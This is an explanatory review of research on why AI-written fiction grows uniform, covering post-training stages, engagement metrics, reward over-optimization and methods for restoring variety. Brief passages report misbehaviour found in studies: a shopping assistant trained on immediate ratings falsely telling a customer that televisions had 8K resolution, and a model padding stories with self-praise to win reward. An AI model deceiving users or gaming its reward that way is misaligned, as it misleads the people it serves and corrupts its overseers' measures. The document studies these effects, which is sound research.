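Shared words don't prove that two stories share a plot, since both could mention a lighthouse and have nothing else in common. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) looked at events instead. One example is a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations from the first part of the story, and none resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery is a landmark in 16. Someone who read only one of these continuations would have no reason to think its details were common.

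To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided stories into segments of 30 or 50 words. From each earlier point in the story, they had a model write 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checked how many contained an event like the one in the segment. The score is then

uniqueness of a segment = weighted average of −log(share of continuations with a similar event)

where continuations from earlier in the story get more weight. An event that turns up in one continuation out of 20 scores about 3, and in an example they print, segments that were apparently never repeated score 13.8. So a story's average depends mainly on how many of its events the model never comes up with.

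Xu and colleagues scored 50 stories from WritingPrompts and 50 summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same starting points. The human stories scored much higher. When LLaMA-3's stories were compared with GPT-4's continuations instead of its own, their scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the WritingPrompts stories, while the gap between human and LLaMA-3 stories was more than 6 points. The small rises show that the two models, though made by different companies, used much the same events.

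However, this method compares human stories only with a model's continuations, not with other human stories. It shows that people write things the models don't, but people could still be repeating one another.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoid this problem by also comparing human stories with each other. They took 44 story ideas from WritingPrompts and, for each, two human stories and two stories from each of ten models. The human stories were 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two in each pair were posted within fifteen minutes of each other, so the second writer had little time to be influenced by the first. A judge reads a reference story and decides which of two others is closer to it in theme, events and outcome. The judge is told to ignore names, setting and style, so two stories wouldn't count as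 similar merely because both feature a lighthouse.

People judged 100 of these sets, two people to a set, and agreed 86% of the time. Three kinds of comparison bear directly on how alike the stories are:

| Reference story by | Choice between | Sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model and a person | 7 | Model's story closer, 100% |
| A model | A different model and a person | 28 | Model's story closer, 91% |
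| A person | Another person and a model | 11 | Model's story closer, 73% |

To judge more sets of stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel used GPT-5 to summarize each story's theme, events and outcome, and another program to compare the summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. It judged 53,240 sets, with much the same result. When the reference story was by a person and one of the two choices was by another person, that choice was closer to the reference only 30.8% of the time. When the reference and one of the choices were by the same model, that choice was closer between 62.6% and around 90% of the time.

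A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Suppose the human stories are points around the edge of a circle and the models' stories are clustered at the centre. Every human story is one radius from the centre, but two points chosen at random on the edge are more than one radius apart two times out of three. The model's story is therefore usually closer, even though the model produces none of the variety around the edge. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results in roughly this way, as convergence on an average story. The compromise that wins a vote among readers of romances, westerns and ghost stories is also near the centre, but a model could end up there simply by learning to predict text.

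They also suggest that this tendency grows with model size. In a second analysis, GPT-5 judged the stories directly, with separate contests for three groups of models. The other person's story was closer to the human reference 50% of the time against small OLMo models, 21.6% against medium-sized open models and 6.8% against four leading models of early 2026. But the groups also differ in training data, training methods and the rivals they faced, so size may not be the reason.

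### Structure

A 250-word story has little room for subplots or flashbacks. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, compared stories averaging nearly 5,000 words. They started with 10,272 published short stories and had an AI model work out a writing prompt that could have led to each one. Five models then wrote stories from those prompts, for a total of 61,608 including the originals. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about each story, most of them about narrative choices and the rest about style. Some of the largest differences were:

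| Narrative choice | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Mentions specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

The human stories also jumped around more in time and had more morally ambiguous heroes. A program could tell human stories from AI ones by narrative choices alone, with an accuracy score of 93.2%. Removing clichés and purple prose from 278 of Gemini's stories barely affected the program's accuracy.

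These choices come close to a formula in that a reader who knows them can predict how an AI story will go. But the contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Russell and colleagues built their list of questions by looking for features on which the six sources differed. Questions chosen without regard to who wrote the stories would probably separate the sources less sharply.

Measures of variety show less uniformity than the lighthouse study did. On average, human stories were about a fifth farther from the human average than a model's stories were from that model's average. The difference is modest, given that many authors wrote the human stories and a single model wrote each set of AI stories. Much of the models' variety probably came from the detailed prompts, which each supplied a different premise.

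Russell and colleagues also report a more striking result: the human story was the most unusual of the six written to a prompt 57.8% of the time, when chance would give 16.7%. They measured how unusual a story was by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the whole collection, five-sixths of which is AI fiction. If human and AI stories form separate groups, a human story has fewer stories from its own group nearby and will look more unusual even if both groups are equally varied. The distances from each group's average don't have this problem.

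### What changes at each stage of training

We can't tell from these comparisons between people and finished models which part of the training is responsible. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF leaves a model's output less diverse than SFT does. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared fiction from copies of a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), taken before post-training and after each of its stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR.

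Each copy had to finish stories that people had written. Li and colleagues used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations from each copy at each point. They then compared the continuations with the real ending.

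They measured three things. For thematic rhythm, a program represents the meaning of each sentence as a point and measures the jump from one sentence to the next:

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

A story that spends five sentences on a kitchen table and then skips ten years scores higher than one that moves forward by the same amount each time. For emotion, Li and colleagues used a second program to label each sentence, then counted those that express conflict, surprise or curiosity. For style, they measured how much the writing varies from story to story, with the human level set at 1.

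The trained copies also received an instruction to continue the story in the same style, which the base model didn't need. As a check, Li and colleagues gave the base model that instruction too. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

| Who wrote the ending | Unevenness | Conflict, surprise or curiosity | Neutral sentences | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.101 | 41% | 29% | 1.00 |
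| Base model | 0.093 | 79% | 13% | 3.02 |
| Base model with instruction | 0.100 | 69% | 19% | 0.70 |
| After SFT | 0.086 | 37% | 35% | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.079 | 22% | 43% | 0.34 |
| After RLVR | 0.079 | 21% | 45% | 0.37 |

Adding the instruction, without changing the model, removed most of the base model's stylistic variety. Some of that variety wasn't worth having. Without the instruction, the base model wrote only about 12 sentences where the original author had written 56, and its style varied much more than the authors' did.

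Much of the narrowing happens before preference optimization. When the baseline is the base model given the instruction, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for about two-thirds of the decline in unevenness and in emotional sentences, and about half of the decline in stylistic variety. Nearly all the rest happens during direct preference optimization (DPO).

But the emotional sentences show that a decline isn't always a loss. The base model wrote far too many of them, and SFT cut their share to 37%, close to the human 41%. DPO then cut it to 22%. If the problem is distance from human fiction, preference optimization caused most of it.

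DPO also reduced variety among the model's answers to the same request the most, and this is the kind of variety that the mathematics of preference training describes. Stylistic variation among the five continuations of a single opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and 37% after DPO, then rose slightly to 43% after RLVR.

In emotion and style, professional fiction was compressed the most. Conflict, surprise and curiosity were 20 percentage points below the human level for *The New Yorker*, compared with 7 points for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar. The trained model wrote endings to all three kinds of story in nearly the same style, and the amateur stories lost less mainly because they were already closer to it. In thematic rhythm, however, StoryStar's stories lost as much as *The New Yorker*'s.

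The program that labels emotions matched the reference labels on only about two-thirds of test sentences. Li and colleagues point out that it makes the same mistakes on human and AI text, which should blur the difference between the two rather than create one. They haven't tested whether readers find the trained model's endings flatter.

Outside OLMo, finished assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all used emotional sentences less often and wrote with a more even rhythm than their base models. The results for style were less consistent across families, and Llama's style varied more after training on the two kinds of amateur fiction.

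### SFT, preferences or the examples themselves?

Li and colleagues followed one sequence of training, so they couldn't tell whether SFT narrows output in general or whether OLMo's particular examples did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares three versions of a smaller OLMo 3 model that all began as the same base model. "Think" learns to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" skips SFT and DPO. The figures below are averages over fifteen tasks, including mathematics and summaries as well as stories. They show how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored:

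| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended up about equally narrow, but they lost their variety at different stages. The study attributes this difference to the SFT examples. Two AI models wrote all of Think's answers, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A model trained to imitate two authors will probably come to sound like them, regardless of who judges its output. SFT had already removed so much of Think's variety that DPO had less left to remove.

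This is the best evidence that preference training doesn't cause all of the uniformity, but the comparison is confounded. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, so Instruct's figure combines an initial loss of variety with a partial recovery. A cleaner experiment would train separate copies of one base model on answers to the same requests, written by people, by one AI model or by many AI models.

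RL seems to do little to make stories more uniform when a program judges the output. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on requests from WritingPrompts, even though its training had no KL penalty. According to the study, its rewards were for tasks such as mathematics and code, and none were for creative writing, so nothing in training rewarded one story over another. This doesn't show that stories would stay varied if a reward model scored them.

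RL-Zero's stories were also no better than the base model's. An AI judge preferred them about half the time, but it preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. When answering one of these requests sixteen times, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, while Think and Instruct each produced about 2.6. The training of Think and Instruct thus made their stories more alike and much more likely to win approval, at least from another AI model.

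Some of the lost variety must have consisted of bad stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the base model out of their comparison because it couldn't write coherent ones. For tasks with right answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by comparing only the correct answers. When it did so, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The same calculation can't be done for fiction because nobody can mark a story correct.

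Thennal D K and Hatzel compared small OLMo models after SFT, DPO and RL, all of which could write coherent stories. The stories resembled one another least after SFT and more after DPO. These results and those from Li and colleagues make it likely that preference optimization narrows fiction further, even when SFT has already narrowed it.

We can't tell from these copies of OLMo how much human preferences contributed, because a GPT model judged some of the pairs in the data used to train Instruct. Typicality bias in human judges could be part of the explanation for other models.

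Comparing copies of a model from before and after a training stage can show that the stage narrowed the output, but not which examples did. To find the source of the lighthouses, someone could remove the 3,053 stories containing the eleven words from OLMo's post-training data and train it again. If the lighthouses disappeared, those stories would be the source. Removing them only from the SFT data, or only from the preference pairs, would show which stage mattered. If another stock setting took over, the cause would have more to do with the training method than with those examples. None of these studies retrained a language model this way.

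The effect of the prompt's wording needs a similar test. Hamilton and Mimno say that more complex prompts produce similar behaviour, but they give no figures. The same model could write thousands of stories from each of three prompts: "Write a story", a one-line idea and a full outline. If the stories became much more varied as the prompts became more detailed, the recurring lighthouses would mainly affect people who make vague requests.

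The stage-by-stage evidence comes only from OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hamilton and Mimno tested small versions of the finished models to save money, and say that larger ones in the same families write similarly. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable models available in early 2026, and found the same lack of variety. None of these studies covers the newer models that have since overtaken all three.

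## Does measured approval track what readers value?

The training that made OLMo's stories more alike also increased their approval from an AI judge. Whether that was a good trade depends on what approval measures. If someone watches one more episode at two in the morning, an app can only record that as approval, even if they wish the next day that they had gone to bed. Researchers call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". Either kind can differ from what people would endorse on reflection.

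### One more episode

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping the bowl would disappear. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If it wants another, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self behaves. In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones.

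For an app that shows serials, the model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an episode to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person would do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each episode, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that the impulsive self wants another episode, which the paper calls "moreishness".

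The averages for one visit are then

episodes watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the episodes that the reflective self wants. The second covers the extra ones that the impulsive self adds, which take up time and give nothing back. If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the reflective self wants ten episodes, and changing p has these effects:

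| Moreishness (p) | Episodes per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | none, because the viewer stays away | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts a user to continue) changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. For example, if an app kept making its cliffhangers stronger, visits would lengthen steadily to 15 episodes, at which point the viewer would get nothing from them. If the cliffhangers became slightly stronger still, the viewer would quit.

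Better episodes could produce the same viewing figures. If the reflective self wanted 15 episodes and p were 0, visits would also last 15 episodes, but the net benefit would be 7.5. The owners of an app that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two cases, even if they care only about their viewers' happiness.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since a cliffhanger can also make an episode more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an episode rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as p rises from 0 to 1. The viewer does best when p is about 0.68 and visits last about 12 episodes. But visits keep getting longer until p is about 0.93, when they last 24 episodes and the viewer's benefit has fallen back to zero. Increasing engagement therefore makes viewers better off up to a point, but the viewing figures don't show where that point is.

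### Asking people what they want

One remedy is to ask readers directly what they want, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants viewed all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

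Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. If the ratings followed a bell curve, participants would prefer a tweet from the engagement ranking to a recent one about 52 times in 100, and about 45 times in 100 for political tweets. The ranking's tweets were also noticeably angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents.

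Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by their own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking. Almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People may be willing to read civil tweets from the other side, but a pool of about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, might not have contained any.

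Preference training uses stated preferences, so the problem in the chips example is a bigger danger for story apps than for AI developers who pay judges. But the judges usually rate a text within minutes of first seeing it.

### Verdicts given too early

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how well first impressions last. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and personal for some people and cold and formal for others.

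After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half from people getting used to the cold ones. Users of the warm versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and these users came to want the warm versions more even as they liked them less.

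A developer who tested the models for only one day would have greatly overestimated how much people would like the warm ones a month later. The developer would still have ranked the models correctly, because people liked the warm versions more throughout. The experiment used conversations about personal problems and politics, so we can't tell whether people would tire as quickly of a plot that an AI model uses often.

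Judges can also approve of an answer before they find out what it leads to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings from customers simulated by another language model. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. An assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation told the customer that two of them did. As this training continued, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. When customers gave their ratings after learning how their purchase had turned out, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

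Fiction rarely has an outcome as clear as buying the wrong television. But someone who rates the opening of a mystery doesn't yet know whether the solution makes sense. If a test measures only whether readers continue, an opening that keeps them reading would score well even if no ending could justify it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if the judges had perfect foresight, the reward model would imitate their choices imperfectly, and training a model for high scores would push it toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Researchers call the result over-optimization. The score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then falls.

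Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized answers against the smaller models, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

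In the simpler of their two methods, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The gain in true quality follows the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, it gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
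|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, whose formula has the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

Part of the explanation is luck. The answer with the highest score is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, just as a year's top bestseller is probably lucky as well as good. If the errors were ordinary random noise, though, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a further problem, which is that the reward model has learned from answers the original model wrote. As training changes that model, the reward model has to score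 text unlike anything the judges compared.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that in creative writing, reward models often favour longer answers and answers that explain their own merits. After training against a standard reward model, one language model added explanations and self-praise equal in length to 22% of its average answer. The figure was about 4% with a different kind of reward model and training method. Some Kindle authors similarly padded their books after Amazon began paying by the page.

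Later research has confirmed the curve, and dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods follow the same formula as reinforcement learning when GPT-4 judges quality.

Collecting fresh judgments during training helps. Wolf and colleagues trained a small model in four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on its latest answers and retraining the reward model. Over-optimization shrank, especially when they kept the data from earlier rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

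The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. In the original experiments it worked like stopping training early: it limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but didn't improve the answers at a given distance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty's usefulness depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If huge errors are extremely rare, a model trained with a weak enough penalty can become as good as you like. If they are less rare, the model can earn an enormous score with answers no better than the original model's, despite the penalty. Huge errors seemed to be extremely rare in the reward models they examined.

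Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons gave better results, but they couldn't find a clear rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one:

achievable gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of K and ln M)

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. The formula fitted the experiments closely, though these also used a large reward model in place of people. It implies that K should grow in step with ln M, since a larger K risks over-optimization and a smaller one wastes data. It also implies that extra data brings slow progress. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 10.3 to 12.6 and the ceiling by about 11%.

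All these experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it is trained to imitate. Even a perfect imitation would reproduce the judge's taste, including any taste for the familiar.

### Experts and general readers

A preregistered study, whose researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance, shows most clearly how much the choice of judges matters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and 28 students and graduates of leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

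In the "prompted" condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including twenty samples of the author's prose. In the "fine-tuned" condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the passages it would have to imitate.

| AI version and question | MFA-trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI |
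|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

Ratios above 1 favour the AI passage, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, so the ratios look more extreme than readers' actual choices. A ratio of 8.16, for example, means that readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models come from the same calculation.

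General readers and MFA-trained readers disagreed about whether the prompted AI passages were better in quality than the human ones. Suppose a reference model used the AI and human styles equally often, and developers trained it on one group's choices with β at 0.1. According to the formula for the optimum, training on general readers' choices would lead the model to use the AI style 95% of the time, while training on MFA-trained readers' choices would lead it to do so about once in 27,000 answers. The developers' choice of which group to hire would therefore determine the finished model's style, even if they didn't intend it to.

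However, general readers did not share a strong taste for AI prose. When they judged the quality of prompted text, their agreement was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to general readers' diverse tastes. Quick or indifferent choices would also lower it, though every reader had to write a few sentences explaining each choice.

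*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found a similar division in five public datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich wording. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how rhetoric and emotion varied. Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI fiction was as good as human fiction, and much of that disagreement may come from differences in their readers.

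Both groups liked the fine-tuned models' writing. With all readers counted together, these models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and clichés were a much weaker sign that a passage was AI-written. An AI detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning used only one author's prose per model and no preference judgments. Readers preferred this imitation of one distinctive writer to both the models' usual prose and a skilled human's attempt, so their approval doesn't always favour an average style. A single model fine-tuned on all 30 authors might have written blander prose.

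Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to fiction in general. The MFA-trained readers had written the human passages, although none judged their own. A 450-word passage doesn't test plot, and writers who excel in their own voice may not be at their best in someone else's. The models also date from 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a later New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

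### The same story, thousands of times

People who use AI models for their own entertainment often ask for fanfiction and sexually explicit stories, which are very different from imitations of prize-winning fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* examines 573,453 English-language conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. The users had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. They asked for fiction in 34% of the conversations. Nearly half of those requests were for fanfiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

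Heavy users dominate these figures. About 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. A company that gave every request equal weight would mostly learn what that 2% wanted.

To measure repetition, the paper groups each user's nearly identical opening requests:

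repetition = 1 − (number of groups ÷ number of conversations)

People with at least two fiction conversations scored 42% on average, the score of someone who began 100 conversations with 58 different requests. The average was 69% among the heaviest 2% of users and 85% among the top ten. One person asked for dozens of versions of a story in which a news editor, Meredith Lexington, travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. In some versions, the scarf she buys at a market is magical. The heaviest user started nearly the same scene from a video game thousands of times.

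*AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that many of these users enjoy seeing endless slight variations of one story. It also considers another explanation, "re-rolling", a term from role-playing games for starting again until you get the result you want. The heaviest user would often send the same request repeatedly, then add part of the latest reply to it and continue, as if that version had been good enough. The logs don't show whether users wanted the variety or were looking for one good version, and the researchers did not interview anyone.

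After getting a version they like, users who are re-rolling should stop or move the story forward, while users who enjoy the variations should ask for another. A frustrated user would also tend to edit the request to correct whatever went wrong, which a contented user would have less reason to do. An experiment could give some users a model with more varied output. If those users asked for the same story less often than other users, at least some of the repetition was a response to the model's sameness.

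Even enjoyment might not last. One Reddit user described being "extremely addicted" to AI story generators after spending a whole week with them. This resembles the reflective self's complaint in the chips model, though a single post can't show how common the feeling is. A company that measures success by counting conversations can't tell from that count whether users are delighted, dissatisfied or compulsive.

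### In defence of formula

This doesn't make a taste for formula a mistake. The romance readers whom Janice Radway interviewed knew how the books would end and wanted them to end that way. They could explain what reading did for them, and they defended the time they spent on it. In the chips model, those judgments belong to the reflective self. A happy ending can tempt the impulsive self, but it can also keep the reflective self interested for longer, which is a real benefit.

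Radway also objected to the comparison between reading and eating that underlies that model. "Readers are not eaters", she wrote in an essay on mass-produced literature. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites the essay to show that readers have never been passive consumers. Two people can finish the same romance with quite different ideas about it, so we can't tell from the book's formula what they got out of it.

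Researchers who test AI fiction often mark stories down for being predictable. *AI Fiction in the Wild* objects that many users ask for genres in which predictability is part of the appeal. In the Meredith Lexington story, a daughter tells her teenage mother, "I come from the future". Critics would probably dislike the line, but it is close to what the user's request implied.

Experts aren't neutral judges either. MFA-trained readers have attended similar programmes, so their higher agreement could reflect shared conventions as well as better discernment. Training a model only on their choices might replace one formula with another. Their judgment is still evidence, because people who write for a living may notice a stale phrase that other readers would notice only after seeing it many times.

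The defence is strongest when readers have chosen the formula, such as when someone picks up a Harlequin novel or writes a hundred words describing the story they want. It is weaker for stories about lighthouse keepers, because people who type "Write a story" haven't asked for a lighthouse keeper. They may not mind the first one, but to find out whether they mind the fifth, researchers would have to give the same person five stories and ask for their opinion after each.

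## Can training be changed so that variety survives?

If a model keeps answering "Write a story" with stories about lighthouse keepers, judges may like those stories best, or training may have exaggerated a slight preference. One way to find out is to train a model to vary its stories. Its scores should fall if judges really want the same story every time. If the scores hold up, judges like other stories just as much, and the original training objective was suppressing them.

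Such experiments can mislead because a new objective may undo narrowing that began elsewhere, such as in the examples used for SFT. Another model also usually judges the quality, so an unchanged score doesn't guarantee that people would like the result as much.

### Raising the reward for rare answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a remedy based on the formula for the optimum, in which an answer's final probability depends on its score and on how often the reference model gave it. Under that formula, two answers A and B end up equally common when

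r(A) + β ln π_ref(A) = r(B) + β ln π_ref(B)

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, adjusts the scores so that this holds for all good answers. The developer decides what score counts as good, then picks as an anchor a good answer that the reference model gives often. Every other good answer receives

new score = r(anchor) + β × ln(π_ref(anchor) ÷ π_ref(answer))

If a model writes nine governess romances for every oil-rig romance and judges like both equally, ordinary preference training keeps that ratio. With β at 0.1, MARA adds 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22 points, to the oil-rig romance's score, and the trained model should then write both equally often.

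MARA also removes differences in score among the good answers. If six judges in ten prefer the governess romance to the oil-rig romance, the model will still write both equally often, provided both score above the threshold. "Equal quality" therefore means that every answer is good enough, a lower standard than giving the best answer available.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a model that designs molecules and on language models, using some language tasks that a program can check and some that it can't. They report more varied output with no loss of quality. Since MARA changes only the reward, the result is good evidence that the usual reward causes at least part of the collapse.

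Stories would be a harder case because MARA makes all texts that score above a reward threshold equally likely, and there are vastly more odd ways to write a story than natural ones. If even a small share of the odd ones scored above the threshold, they could make up most of the output.

### Preferring rare winners

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual DPO training but changes the pairs the model learns from. Normally, the model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the developer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, instead picks the rarest answer near the top as the winner and the most common answer near the bottom as the loser. If scores ran from 0 to 10 and "near" meant within 20% of either end, the winner might be an unusual story that scored 8.3, and the loser a clumsy version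 of the plot the model writes most often.

In one test of DivPO, taste hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small assistant, had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and any correctly formatted answer earned full marks. The assistant still named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO made its answers even less varied. DivPO improved variety by up to 30% over the original assistant and up to 45.6% over DPO, and its answers also scored higher than DPO's on a separate reward model.

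A preference for the name Astrid can't explain the loss of variety under DPO, because Astrid received no more reward than any other name. The loss of variety fits Sinha and colleagues' argument that training reinforces common answers more often simply because they are common.

Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. One task asked only for five keywords to go with a title, which makes variety easy to count but leaves out the plot.

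### Rewarding a group of stories

A reward model that scores each story alone has no penalty for crowding. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, add one. Their method, DivLM, has the model write ten stories for each prompt and scores them as a group:

1. A judge model and some simple rules check that each story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary on itself. A story must pass at least two of these three checks to earn anything for variety.
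2. The judge labels each story's genre, style and tone. Stories earn most when the ten are spread evenly across the categories. With three tones, the ideal is four stories in one tone and three in each of the others.
3. A story earns less if it shares names with the rest. If its only named character has a name that also appears in three of the other nine stories, its mark for names falls from 1 to (1 − 3/9)⁵, or 0.13.

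Before this stage, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. They then added back 60% of the changes that had turned the base model into an assistant. The table shows what each step contributed. Its last row shows the results when they re-ran a method by Chung and colleagues (2025) on the same model. That method also alters preference training to encourage stories that differ in meaning.

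| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Genres, tones and styles covered | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| Extra fiction only | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.174 |
| Group reward only | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.167 |
| Both steps (DivLM) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.226 |
| Chung and colleagues' method | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.236 |

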